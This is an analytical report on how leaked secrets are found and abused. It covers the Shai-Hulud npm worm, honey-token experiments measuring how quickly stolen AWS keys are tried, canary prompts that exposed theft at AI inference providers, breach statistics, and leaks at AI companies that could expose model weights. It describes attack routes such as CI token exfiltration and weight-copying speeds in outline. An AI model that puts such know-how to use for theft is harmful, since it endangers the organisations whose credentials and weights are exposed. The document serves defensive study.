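In November 2025 a self-spreading program, Shai-Hulud 2, infected hundreds of packages on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, traces the start of the attack to a GitHub setting that let a stranger's proposed change trigger a CI job with access to secrets.

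1. A developer or a CI runner installed an infected package. npm lets a package run a script before installation finishes, and the script started the malware. Nearly all infections began this way.
2. The malware copied the machine's environment variables. In about two-thirds of cases it also ran TruffleHog to search the disk for more secrets.
3. It looked for a GitHub token on the machine and used it to create a public repository, where it uploaded what it had found. If there was no token, it searched GitHub for an earlier victim's upload and used a token from that.
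4. With stolen npm tokens it published infected versions of the victim's own packages, which other people then installed.

The malware also tried to register each machine as a CI runner that the attackers could control remotely, but three days after the outbreak GitGuardian had seen no real attempt to use this access.

The uploads were public, which gave researchers a rare view of what is stored on working machines. The malware's scan reported 339,000 distinct secrets, but many were false alarms, some of them from a file the malware had brought with it. After filtering, GitGuardian counted 294,842 copies of 33,185 distinct secrets on 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets were still live when GitGuardian tested them, and owners had probably revoked others by then.

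The 33,185 distinct secrets average about 4.8 per machine, of which about 0.5 were live. Few machines were near the average. In GitGuardian's breakdown, 3,869 machines held no more than about ten secrets and 405 held more than a hundred. Those 405 alone would account for more than 40,000 secrets, which exceeds the distinct total, so the breakdown must count repeated copies or secrets that several machines shared. GitGuardian's web page gives the share of machines with more than ten secrets as 44%, which matches the breakdown. Its full report gives about 30%, but in the breakdown that is the share with more than twenty.

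GitGuardian and Wiz both found more infections on shared build machines (CI runners) than on developers' own computers, though neither method is exact. GitGuardian classified 59% of the infected machines as CI runners. Wiz, which collected more of the uploads and judged the type of machine from its settings, classified only 23% as developers' machines. This matters because a runner often holds the secrets of a whole project rather than one person's.

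The sample is a poor guide to machines in general, for reasons that do not all point the same way:

- The worm reached only machines that installed an infected JavaScript package during the outbreak. By Wiz's count, two packages caused more than 60% of infections, so the habits of a few projects weigh heavily.
- CI runners install packages afresh for every job, which makes them more likely to catch the worm than a laptop whose packages are already in place.
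- The malware's step for collecting cloud secrets failed almost everywhere. It also did not look in the folders where AI agents keep their notes, a place where GitGuardian expects more secrets.
- Several machines may belong to one organisation. Entro Security's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* connected the stolen data to 1,195 organisations, including major banks and governments.

The smaller GhostAction campaign of September 2025 offers a rough comparison. Attackers added malicious commits to people's repositories and stole an estimated 3,325 secrets, according to Daily Security Review's *GhostAction Supply Chain Attack on GitHub Exposes 3,325 Secrets*. At least 817 repositories were affected, which gives about four secrets each. The similarity to 4.8 per machine may be a coincidence, since a repository and a machine are different units, but in both cases one successful infection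 typically yielded a handful of secrets and occasionally many more.

Later worms have searched more widely. it-daily's *Shai-Hulud Worm Scans 469 Locations for Credentials* describes a variant that checks 469 places on a machine. GitGuardian describes ChainDrop, a 2026 relative that hit 444 packages. Its code starts when a developer opens an infected branch of a project or begins a session in Claude Code or the editor VS Code. Forbidding package scripts at installation would have stopped most of Shai-Hulud 2 but would not stop ChainDrop.

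### Where expiry stops helping

The Shai-Hulud 2 outbreak also shows how expiry limits the use of stolen secrets. According to Wiz, about 2.5% of the secrets that the malware's scan reported had passed a login test, and more than half of those were short-lived tokens. By December 1, a week after the outbreak, thousands of these tokens had expired without anyone having to notice the theft. Only 25 still worked, compared with more than 60% of the stolen npm tokens.

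Expiry protects a secret only if the thief doesn't use it before it expires. Many CI systems now use workload identity federation, in which each job requests an OIDC token to prove its identity to a cloud provider or package registry. Malicious code running inside the job can also request a token, then use it at once or send it to a waiting server. Until the token expires, the provider or registry can't distinguish the thief from the real job.

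Attackers stole short-lived CI tokens at scale in May 2026. *Megalodon* (Prabhu, 2026) describes a campaign that added malicious CI instructions, disguised as routine improvements, to 5,561 GitHub repositories within six hours. The code created OIDC tokens and sent them out before the jobs had finished. The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign that month, whose victims included OpenAI, also took short-lived CI tokens. In the tj-actions attack, most such tokens had expired in the logs before anyone could use them. The tokens were no weaker in 2026, but the attackers collected them while the jobs were still running.

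Even a token that expires after ten minutes can do lasting damage. If it allows publishing a package, a thief can release an infected version that remains available after the token expires, and the next machine to install it may hold permanent keys. The thief could also use the token to read a long-lived secret from the company's secret store.

Token expiry protects very large files better than small ones. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy about 75 gigabytes in ten minutes, roughly a twentieth of Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. A faster connection would let the thief copy the weights sooner, and malicious code that stayed on the runner could keep requesting new tokens. The remaining protection depends on whether the company lets any CI job read the weights, and on how long such a job can run before someone looks at it.

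## How fast leaked keys are found and used

Researchers plant keys to learn whether strangers find and try leaked secrets, which scans don't show. A researcher creates a real key that gives access to nothing of value and leaves it where a careless developer might. The key has no legitimate users, so every logged attempt to use it comes from someone who found it.

### How a planted key works

Most published tests use keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Criminals want these keys because they can use them to rent powerful computers and mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. The keys also suit researchers, because an account's owner can block a key from doing anything while AWS still records what its holder tries.

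Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, describe a system they built at the software company Atlassian to make such keys in bulk. Each key comes with a rule that denies every action, and the system records where the key was placed. When a stranger tries the key, they get an error message and AWS logs the failure. A program that watches the log then sends an alert with the stranger's internet address, software and attempted action. Because each key goes to only one place, the alert also shows where the key leaked.

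Bourke and Grzelak published new keys on two websites every half hour for about a week. On a site that hosts code repositories, strangers used 82% of the keys, always 30 minutes after publication, give or take 15 seconds. The timing was so regular that the strangers must have been using programs. The delay was probably the time the site took to show new files in its search results.

The other site was a paste service, where people post snippets of text. Strangers tried only 9% of the keys planted there, and waited between 12 and 48 hours to do so. But each post got about 60 views in its first few minutes and hardly any afterwards, so programs had almost certainly copied the keys straight away. A planted key therefore shows when someone first tried it, which can be long after it was first copied, and it can't detect a thief who never tests it.

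### Minutes on GitHub, longer elsewhere

The fastest published time from leak to use is one minute, reported in *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, a 2020 test by the consumer technology website Comparitech. Its researchers put AWS keys in public GitHub repositories, and the first intruder listed the account's servers, users and permissions. When the researchers published a key with different permissions, they logged more than 1,000 requests to start new machines within a minute, all for the largest sizes. Requests in the whole test came from 547 internet addresses, mostly within an hour of each leak. Comparitech doesn't give the number of keys or an average delay, so one minute is best read as the fastest case rather than a typical one.

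Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* (2023) describes a more careful test. The researchers copied random public repositories, added an AWS key to a random file and immediately deleted it, so it remained only in the commit history. An automated operation found and used the key within five minutes. It made more than 400 requests in seven minutes to explore the account, then started large machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. The mining worked only because the researchers had overridden the restrictions that AWS automatically placed on the key.

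These thieves never found keys that the researchers had encoded in Base64, a simple and reversible way of rewriting text, although free scanners can decode it. They also seemed to keep a list of AWS accounts that leaked keys repeatedly, presumably to avoid researchers. Unit 42's account ended up on the list, so the team had to create new accounts for each leak. Tests that reuse one account may therefore miss the more careful thieves.

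GitHub makes this speed possible by publishing a feed of public activity. An account can query the feed 5,000 times an hour, which Unit 42 considers enough to read public files almost as soon as developers post them. Other sites have no equally convenient feed. The security blog post *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac.me, 2024) describes a key that nobody used during a week in a public GitLab repository. The post suggests that attackers concentrate on GitHub because it has more victims and its feed makes new files easy to find. The post adds that GitHub delays the feed slightly so that its own scanner can reach leaked keys first.

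In 2024, the security company Clutch Security tested the widest range of sites by leaving AWS keys on them. Attackers used the keys within minutes on GitHub and Docker Hub (a public library of Docker images), within hours on Pastebin and on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, and after one to five days on most other sites. Nobody used the keys left on npm. Attackers can download npm packages as easily as Python ones, so the difference probably reflects which sites they were searching automatically in 2024. The 2025 and 2026 worms used npm heavily, so a repeat of the test might give a different result.

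Pack (2024) reports in *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys* that three days passed before anyone tried a key in the source code of a shopping website. This was one key on one site, and Pack notes that a program may have copied the key much earlier.

### Hiding the repository again

Developers who notice a leak often try to take the file down. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026) describes a June 2026 test of how well that works. A developer put live AWS keys in 75 private repositories and made each one public for a set period before hiding it again. The five periods ranged from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories for each.

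In a test by a developer who writes as peternovakdev, the earliest use of a leaked key came six minutes after its repository became public, and most first uses came after about eight minutes. No outsider used a key from a repository that was public for only 60 seconds, although the developer had expected a minute to be enough. A delay in GitHub's feed would explain the result.

Of the 139 recorded uses, 38 came after the repository was private again, and one operation kept re-checking its collected keys for a day. Hiding a repository quickly can keep strangers from finding a key, but only revoking the key stops people who already have it from using it.

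Outsiders used keys from at most 42 of the 75 repositories, so even on GitHub a leaked key isn't always tested. The developer openly acknowledges that alarming results benefit them, since they plan to sell a service that warns customers when a repository becomes public.

### Keys inside AI prompts

A key can also leak through a channel that looks private. Developers send code and configuration files, including any keys in them, to AI models, often through companies that run models for others. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test of whether anyone reads this traffic. Moore's team at Dragos, an industrial security company, planted secrets in about two million prompts.

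The prompts went out from July to November 2026. Each carried secrets that existed nowhere else, including web links and AWS keys to empty accounts. When somebody tried a key or opened a link, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from and which model and service had received that prompt.

Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026). In the largest breach, they took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained about 200 AWS keys. Some of the keys were in requests that the provider rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers copied traffic as it entered the provider's systems. None of the three providers knew until Dragos told them.

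The attackers tried some keys within hours. They made tens of thousands of requests. They listed stored files, searched for more secrets, tried to switch on AI models at the account's expense and tried to create new users for themselves. Secrets that Dragos had sent to two providers turned up on one rented server, so a single attacker had probably broken into both.

Attackers took hours to use these keys, longer than they usually take with keys leaked on GitHub, but these keys also lacked the protection of GitHub's scanner. Nobody scans stolen prompts for keys and warns the owner or AWS, so a real customer would probably have learned of the theft only from what the thief did next.

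A couple of hundred keys is about one for every 10,000 prompts Dragos sent. But the attackers took everything in the periods when they were active and, as far as anyone knows, little outside them, so the average is a poor guide to the risk to any one request. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the providers were also handling real customers' requests, and that Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

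Some people read prompts without breaking into any system. They offered the lowest price on a marketplace where anyone can sell access to models, turned on logging and read what customers sent. One person, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to a server as its administrator.

Dragos reports that from July to October, an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the planted links in over half of the prompts its models received, including about two-thirds of the requests that customers' settings marked as not to be stored. Someone posted one link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

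The blog post *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax has since acknowledged that an internal security monitor extracted links from forwarded requests and automated programs opened them. MiniMax says it has shut the process down and found no evidence that prompts reached third parties. Opening a link shows that someone or something processed the prompt, but it is weaker evidence of bad intent than trying a password.

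In response to the study, OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three of them and withdrawn the no-storage label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It is also adapting Dragos's method to run such checks continuously.

### Who tries the keys

Someone who uses a planted key may be a thief, a security company looking for leaks to report, or a researcher. The log usually shows what they did, and sometimes that is enough to tell which of these they are.

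Most of the 139 key uses in the 75-repository test only checked whether a key worked. One operation, on two rented servers, accounted for 126 uses, all of which only asked AWS to identify the key, the same harmless login test that researchers use. Another machine ran TruffleHog and checked eight keys once each. The remaining five uses, all from one machine and involving two of the repositories, listed the account's servers and databases.

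The number of times a leaked key is used is a poor measure of how many people found it, since one persistent program can account for most of the uses. A login test also doesn't reveal a motive, because a criminal would check that a key works before selling it, and a security company might check before warning the owner. The operation that kept re-checking keys looks more like someone maintaining a stock of them, but Codatus has no proof of that.

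Pack's GitHub key drew so many alerts that Pack switched them off, and almost all came from a single company. The repository's name made it obvious that the key was a test, which may have kept thieves away. Some finders never use the key at all. GitGuardian and a service called leakscanner emailed the owner of the 75 repositories about ten of them, and none of the logged uses could be traced to either. Gizmodo's *Amazon Engineer Leaked Private Encryption Keys. Outside Analysts Discovered Them in Minutes* describes a real leak that ended well because the finders didn't use the keys. An AWS engineer published nearly a gigabyte of files, including passwords and keys, and the outsiders who found them warned Amazon immediately.

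Attempts to start cryptocurrency-mining machines show that criminals act quickly on leaked keys when there is money to make. Planted keys are less useful for learning what intruders would do with more access, because AWS denies nearly every action they try and the intrusion ends where a real theft would begin. Bourke and Grzelak saw most intruders try one or two actions, often a search for open file storage, and give up when those failed. A few ran scripts that tried every action AWS offers.

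These results apply only partly to AI companies. An AWS key has a recognisable form, works from anywhere and has an obvious use, whereas a token for a company's internal training cluster may have none of these properties. Mass scanners would probably ignore such a token, but an attacker targeting that company might not. The tests on public sites weren't designed to attract targeted attackers, since the repositories they used didn't appear to belong to anyone in particular.

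### How quickly owners and providers react

The quickest defence is automatic. GitHub scans public files for keys and notifies the services that issued them. AWS then quarantines its keys by removing their more dangerous permissions, such as starting machines. Quarantine does not revoke a key, so thieves can still log in with it. In one of Unit 42's leaks, they began exploring the account about four minutes after AWS quarantined the key. Unit 42 judged that quarantine would nevertheless have prevented the mining.

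Quarantine times vary more than one might expect from an automatic system:

| Leak | Time to quarantine |
|---|---|
| New file on GitHub, 2023 (Unit 42) | Within 2 minutes |
| GitLab with paid secret detection switched on, 2024 (ramimac.me) | 22 seconds |
| GitLab with default settings, 2024 (ramimac.me) | None in a week |
| Private GitHub repositories made public, 2026 (Codatus) | 4.5 to 9 hours |

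The slow result in 2026 may have to do with how the keys became public. Unit 42 pushed new files to public repositories, while the later test exposed files that were already there, and GitHub may take longer to check those. If so, a company that accidentally makes a private repository public gets much less help than a developer who publishes a single new file containing a key.

AWS also contacts people when their keys leak. adamj.eu's *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* (2019) describes how a participant in a programming workshop at a conference accidentally published one of the teacher's keys afterwards. AWS phoned the teacher within minutes, but the teacher was listening to another talk and didn't answer.

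Owners who have to revoke leaked keys themselves are far slower. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median of 94 days to fix a secret found in a GitHub repository. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that had been live in 2022, and 64% still worked. If owners revoked secrets at a steady rate with a median of 94 days, only about 0.03% would survive three years, so the figures suggest two very different groups of owners. Verizon's median probably describes leaks that somebody eventually fixed, while GitGuardian's sample includes many that nobody will ever fix.

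### The race between thief and owner

A simple model shows how much these speeds matter. Suppose that attackers take A minutes on average to use a leaked key, and that revocation takes R minutes on average. Suppose also that each event is equally likely in every minute until it happens, so that both waiting times follow an exponential distribution. In any given minute the attacker arrives with a chance of about 1/A and revocation with a chance of about 1/R. The attacker's share of the total is the chance of winning the race:

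(1/A) / (1/A + 1/R) = R / (A + R)

If attackers take 5 minutes on average and the owner takes an hour, the attacker wins 60/65 of the time, or 92%. The table shows results for other speeds. Its last row uses Verizon's median of 94 days, or an average of about 136 days in this model.

| Average time to revocation | Attackers average 5 minutes | Attackers average 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (automatic) | 29% | 0.05% |
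| 1 hour | 92% | 1% |
| 136 days | More than 99.99% | 98% |

An owner who reacts within an hour will usually be too late on GitHub, but in time on a site where attackers take days. If the owner takes months, the attackers' speed hardly matters. The outcome then depends on whether anybody looks for the key at all, and the model leaves out the chance that nobody does. On Atlassian's two test sites, strangers used 82% of keys on one and 9% on the other within the week, so a slow owner would face roughly those odds of having a leaked key used.

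Real attackers are also more regular than the model assumes. If they always take exactly 5 minutes, because a delay in GitHub's feed holds everyone back equally, the chance that the key still works when they try it is e^(−5/R), where R is the average revocation time in minutes. That chance is still 92% when revocation averages an hour, but when it averages 2 minutes, the chance falls from 29% to 8%. A short fixed delay in the feed therefore helps a great deal when revocation is fast and automatic, but makes almost no difference when owners revoke keys slowly.

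The first visitor may also be harmless. If one visitor in ten is a criminal and visitors arrive at random, an average of 5 minutes apart, the first criminal arrives after 50 minutes on average. A criminal would arrive before the owner who takes an hour 55% of the time, and before the system that takes 2 minutes only 4% of the time. The one-in-ten figure is an illustration, because no test has measured the share of visitors who are criminals well.

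Revoking a leaked key can still keep a thief who is already using it from copying all the data. At one gigabit per second, a thief cut off after an hour would have copied less than a third of Kimi K3's weights. But revoking the key stops the copying only if the thief has no other way in. The attackers in the Dragos study tried to create their own users on the accounts they reached, and such users keep working after the owner revokes the original key.

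## How often stolen credentials start or spread a breach

Planted keys show how soon strangers try a leaked secret, but not how often a real one leads to a breach. Breach statistics come from break-ins that have already happened, in which investigators worked out how the intruder got in and moved around. Investigators usually call secrets "credentials", and most of their figures don't separate employee passwords from API keys.

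### Where the cases come from

The largest yearly collection of breach cases is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, a telecoms company, gathers anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, and converts them to a common format. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. The report counts an incident as a breach only if somebody confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party.

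Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote one of the appendices, explains that a case appears only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, the record contains enough detail, and it reaches a contributor. Blocked attacks and undiscovered thefts are therefore missing. The missing thefts matter most for model weights, because a spy has good reason to stay hidden, whereas a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches and state-affiliated groups in about 15%, but Verizon acknowledges that it may overcount ransomware because those cases are so easy to find.

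Verizon also excludes cases from a calculation when the relevant detail is unknown, so its figures for how breaches begin cover only those whose starting point investigators established. A login with a valid password looks like normal use, so investigators may miss it more often than they miss an exploited software flaw. If so, the published share for credentials is too low.

### Why the share fell from 22% to 13%

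Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and by abusing credentials in 13%, down from 22%. These figures exclude breaches caused by staff mistakes or by insiders misusing their access.

Part of the fall came from Verizon adding pretexting to its list of ways a breach can start. Pretexting means deceiving someone in a live exchange. If an attacker phones an employee, poses as the IT help desk, gets a password and logs in with it, the breach can now count as starting with the phone call instead of the password. Without this change, credential abuse would have been at 16%, so the new category accounts for three points of the nine-point fall.

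The sample changed too. The previous edition covered 12,195 breaches, according to the security association ASIS International. The new one covers nearly twice as many, partly because Verizon recruited more contributors and partly because it collected data in bulk on public extortion and espionage campaigns. A campaign that uses one flaw against a hundred organisations presumably adds a hundred breaches that began with a flaw.

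The number of breaches that began with credentials probably rose, but their share fell because other kinds of breach grew faster in the dataset. Under the old method, credentials were the starting point in 16% of the 19,905 breaches in the calculation, or about 3,200. The year before, 22% of 12,195 would be about 2,700, and the true figure was lower because the 12,195 includes staff mistakes and insider misuse. Verizon also looked in more places, so neither the count nor the share shows whether criminals are using stolen credentials more or less than before.

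The share of breaches that start with credential abuse varies widely around the 13% average. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), it ranges from 5% to 25% depending on the region. Among the industries the summary examines in detail, it ranges from 8% in education and public administration to 15% in finance. The summary gives no such figure for the information sector, which includes software companies.

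### A second set of cases

Stolen credentials were the way in for 9% of the intrusions in Google Cloud's yearly Mandiant report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a digest of press coverage. Like Verizon, Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, leaves out cases where it could not identify the way in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 into what Google Cloud (2026) describes as targeted attacks. SecurityWeek gives separate figures for break-ins to cloud systems.

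| How the intruder got in | Verizon, all cases | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Phishing messages (Mandiant: email only) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Pretexting (Mandiant: voice phishing only) | 6% | 11% | 23% |

The two sources agree closely on software flaws. Neither Google nor Mandiant is on Verizon's list of contributors, so direct sharing of cases doesn't explain the agreement. But both samples include victims of a ransomware gang's campaign that exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software.

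Mandiant and Verizon report different figures for credentials mainly because they categorise breaches differently. Mandiant has a separate category, "prior compromise", for cases where one group breaks in and passes its access to another. This category made up 10% of the total and doesn't show how the first group got in. Some of those groups surely used stolen passwords, so Mandiant's 9% for credentials is probably too low. Mandiant also investigates only for organisations that hire it, while Verizon's sample includes thousands of small businesses.

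The cloud column is the closest match for an AI company, which trains and serves its models on large, often rented clusters. Stolen credentials account for a larger share of cases there, and software flaws for a much smaller share. Third-party compromise accounts for another 17% of cloud cases, and some of those also involve stolen credentials. In 2025, for example, thieves took access tokens from the sales-software company Salesloft and used them to copy Salesloft customers' data from Salesforce.

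It is hard to tell how breach statistics count such token thefts. Push Security, which sells protection against them, says it isn't clear which of Verizon's categories of initial access includes them, or whether any does. The figures are therefore least clear about the tokens and keys that programs use to log in, which are the secrets that leak most often from code.

### The way in and the way onward

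Intruders can use a stolen credential to get into an organisation or to move from one system to another. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share of breaches that began with it.

For model weights, how an intruder moves after breaking in matters more than how they got in. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a public website gains only that web server's permissions, which are unlikely to include reading the weights. To reach them, the intruder needs an identity with more permissions, which a stored password or token can provide. An exception would be a flaw in a machine that already holds the weights, such as an inference server.

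Credential abuse began 13% of breaches and occurred in 39%, so 26% involved it only after beginning some other way. In some of these, a stolen password may still have given the intruder access, because phishing and pretexting, which began 22% of breaches, are common ways to steal passwords. If an intruder phishes a password and logs in with it, phishing comes first and credential abuse second. Assuming each breach has one recorded beginning, the share in which the intruder got in without deceiving anyone and then used a credential to move further is between 4% and 26%. It is 4% if every phishing and pretexting case went on to involve credential abuse, and 26% if none did. Verizon's published totals don't allow a narrower estimate.

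In a separate analysis, Verizon looked more directly at how intruders gain permissions once inside, using a smaller set of incidents with enough technical detail to identify the methods. In 20% of them, the intruder copied credentials from the memory of a Windows computer, where the system keeps them for logged-in users. Intruders exploited a flaw to gain permissions in 9%, although the next sentence of Verizon's report implies 17%. Copying credentials was more common by either figure.

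In some organisations, an intruder can easily get from an ordinary account to a powerful one. Verizon reports on maps of who can control which accounts and machines inside organisations. In 16% of the organisations, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator's account or an essential system. The figure is probably a poor guide to a frontier AI company, which may keep its weights behind separate approvals that such maps don't cover.

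Brokers who sell access to hacked organisations typically charge about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's, which costs more because the buyer doesn't have to gain further permissions. Intruders also stole credentials in 28% of breaches, and they can use or sell these for further breaches.

Mandiant's cases suggest that careful intruders have plenty of time to spread a breach with stolen credentials. According to Google Cloud, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. The median was also 122 days for North Korean workers hired under false identities. Spies who were never caught aren't in these figures and may have stayed longer.

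### Do credentials decide how far an attack goes?

GitGuardian argues that stolen credentials often start or spread breaches. In its commentary on Verizon's figures, the company distinguishes entry, which gives an attacker a foothold, from expansion, which turns that foothold into damage, and says credentials are central to expansion. GitGuardian sells secret scanners, so it benefits if customers accept this argument.

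Some evidence suggests that intruders turn to credentials after the first step far more often than to software flaws. Exploited flaws began 31% of breaches and featured somewhere in 32%, so intruders who got in by other means rarely exploited a flaw later. The 32% comes from a slightly different set of breaches that includes staff mistakes, and the comparable figure may be a few points higher. Credentials began 13% of breaches and featured somewhere in 39%. Many of the added cases may be phished passwords, but later use of credentials still seems far more common than later use of flaws. Data on how intruders gain permissions also supports this.

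In 61% of breaches, investigators recorded no credential abuse at any stage. They will have missed some cases, though probably not enough to make credentials a feature of nearly every attack. GitGuardian's claim is about how far attacks go, and testing it would require comparing the damage in breaches with and without stolen credentials, which Verizon's report does not do. Credentials appear to be the most common way investigators see intruders get further after breaking in. It is unknown whether taking credentials away would stop intruders or only make them switch to another method.

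GitGuardian also overstates the rise in the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw, because it gives the previous year's figure as 18% instead of 20%. The 18% comes from Verizon's separate count of breaches in which intruders exploited a flaw at any stage.

### The inverse error

The 39% is the share of breaches that involve a credential, not the share of leaked credentials that lead to a breach. Confusing the two is the inverse error. Martin-Vegue similarly warns against taking the 48% of breaches with ransomware as an organisation's chance of being hit by it.

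Credential abuse can be common among breaches even if few leaked secrets lead to one. Verizon found credential abuse in 39% of 19,905 breaches, or about 7,800 cases. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, which overlaps with Verizon's period by ten months. That is roughly one known breach involving credential abuse for every 3,700 leaked secrets, or 0.03%.

This ratio isn't the true chance either, because Verizon sees only some of the world's breaches. If it saw one in a hundred, the corrected ratio would be 2.7%. But many of the 7,800 cases involved phished or purchased passwords that never appeared on GitHub. Many of the 28.65 million secrets no longer worked or opened nothing valuable, so the chance for a working secret that protects something important could be far higher than the average.

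A subtler version of the error concerns ransomware. Verizon checked whether ransomware victims had suffered an earlier credential leak, often through an infostealer, a type of malware that copies saved passwords from a computer. It found no such leak within the year for 27% of them. Of the rest, half had one in the 95 days before the gang named them as victims. SpyCloud sells monitoring of stolen credentials, and its *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* stresses that 73% did have a leak and treats this as proof that infostealer infections lead to ransomware.

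The 73% means little unless we also know how many similar organisations had a leak but no ransomware. Suppose ransomware hits 100 of 10,000 organisations in a year, and 73 of those 100 had an earlier leak.

- If 3,000 of the 10,000 had a leak, the risk was 73 in 3,000 (2.4%) for those that leaked and 27 in 7,000 (0.4%) for the rest. A leak would go with a sixfold higher risk.
- If 7,300 had a leak, the risk was 1% for both groups, and a leak would reveal nothing about who was in danger.

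Verizon doesn't report what share of unharmed organisations had a leak, but the small organisations in its data had a median of seven leaks a year, and the larger ones about 20. If seven leaks fell at random through the year, there would be an 88% chance of at least one in any given 95-day period. Real leaks tend to come in batches, which lowers that chance, but a leak in the three months before an attack is still weak evidence that the leak caused the attack.

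Even a sixfold difference might not be due to the leaks. Organisations with careless staff and old software probably leak more passwords and also leave more flaws open to attack. To learn how often leaked secrets cause breaches, researchers would have to track a set of real leaks over time and check whether an intruder used each secret in a breach.

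## Leaks and break-ins at AI companies

General leak scans and breach statistics don't separate AI companies from other organizations. Evidence specific to AI companies comes from a scan of some of the best-known private ones and from incidents that companies, reporters or the intruders disclosed. In these incidents, outsiders ran restricted models, copied credentials and got into internal code. A leaked token found in the scan came closest to private weights.

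### Wiz's scan of the Forbes AI 50

In November 2025 Wiz published the results of a search for leaked secrets at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. Most of these companies don't train frontier models. The list includes Anthropic, but also companies such as Glean, which sells workplace search tools. Google and Meta aren't on it because they are publicly traded.

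Wiz's researchers assumed that GitHub, the companies and other security vendors had already scanned the obvious places. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a search of full commit histories, CI job logs and gists, which are snippets of text that developers share on GitHub. The search also covered forks, which are users' copies of someone else's repository, including deleted forks. GitHub can keep a deleted fork's commits available, so deleting the fork doesn't reliably remove a secret.

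The researchers also looked at the accounts of people who work for these companies, so a company key in an engineer's hobby project could count as a leak by the employer. GitHub shows some of an organisation's members publicly. To find others, the researchers went through the organisation's followers, code contributors, accounts that mentioned the company, and related accounts on Hugging Face and npm, then checked the candidates by hand and with software. They also searched for keys that many scanners don't recognise, such as those for Weights & Biases, a service that AI researchers use to record training runs.

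Wiz found a verified secret at 65% of the companies. "Verified" normally means that the secret passed a login test, though the post doesn't define it. The percentage excludes a few companies with no GitHub presence, as SecurityWeek also reports, though the post's opening makes it sound like a share of all 50. It can't be, because 32 companies would be 64% and 33 would be 66%. The post doesn't say how many companies Wiz left out. If it was between one and ten, then 26 to 32 companies had a leak, which is 52% to 64% of the whole list.

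A company can have many repositories, so rates per company tend to be higher than rates per repository. At the upper limit of 0.31% from Marshall's GitLab scan, a company would need about 340 public repositories to have a 65% chance of leaking at least one live secret. Some AI companies and their staff may well have that many together, and Wiz also searched places that a plain repository scan misses. Wiz's 65% figure therefore isn't evidence that AI companies are more careless than other software companies, which Wiz didn't scan for comparison.

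The smallest company with a leak had no public repositories and 14 members on GitHub. The largest one without a leak had 60 public repositories and 28 members. Wiz thinks this company probably manages its secrets well, but the company may also have been lucky. At Marshall's rate, 60 repositories would contain no live secret about 83% of the time, although searching staff accounts as well makes a clean result less likely. The big frontier developers have far more staff and code than either company, so it would be surprising if any of them had never leaked a secret. The risk to their weights depends on which secrets they leaked.

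### What the leaked keys opened

Wiz describes leaks at three of the companies. LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models, had leaked several keys to its own monitoring service, LangSmith. Some of the keys let a holder manage the company's account and list its members. Wiz says attackers value such lists, presumably because they show whom to target next. ElevenLabs, which sells computer-generated speech, had left a key to its own service in an MCP configuration file. Both companies fixed the problem promptly.

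The third company did not allow Wiz to name it. A Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 of the company's private models. Employees had also leaked Weights & Biases keys that exposed the training data for many private models.

That Hugging Face token may have let a thief skip the hardest step in reaching the weights, which is moving through the company's network or taking over a second account. A private model on Hugging Face is normally a repository that holds the weight files, so anyone with a token that can read it can download them. Wiz says the token gave "access" to the models, but doesn't list its permissions or report that anyone else had used it.

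The leak's severity depends on what the models were. A company with 1,000 private models probably made most of them by customising smaller ones or running experiments, since nobody trains 1,000 frontier models. A frontier developer may also keep its best weights in its own storage, as OpenAI describes doing, where a Hugging Face token would be useless. But this was one of fewer than 50 companies, and a single token apparently gave access to its private weights. The case shows that one leaked credential can expose the weights when a company stores them on an outside service.

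Hugging Face tokens can also carry write permission, as 237 of those in Ayrey's scan did. A thief with write access to a public model could replace it with a tampered version, which other people would then install. For a famous model, this can be a serious supply-chain risk, but it doesn't bring the thief any closer to secret weights, because anyone can already download a public model. Stealing a private model requires only read permission.

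Almost half of the warnings that Wiz sent either never reached the company or got no reply, and many of the companies had no official channel for such reports. Even an AI company that revokes keys quickly once it knows about a leak will leave them working if nobody reads the warning.

### Two xAI keys on GitHub

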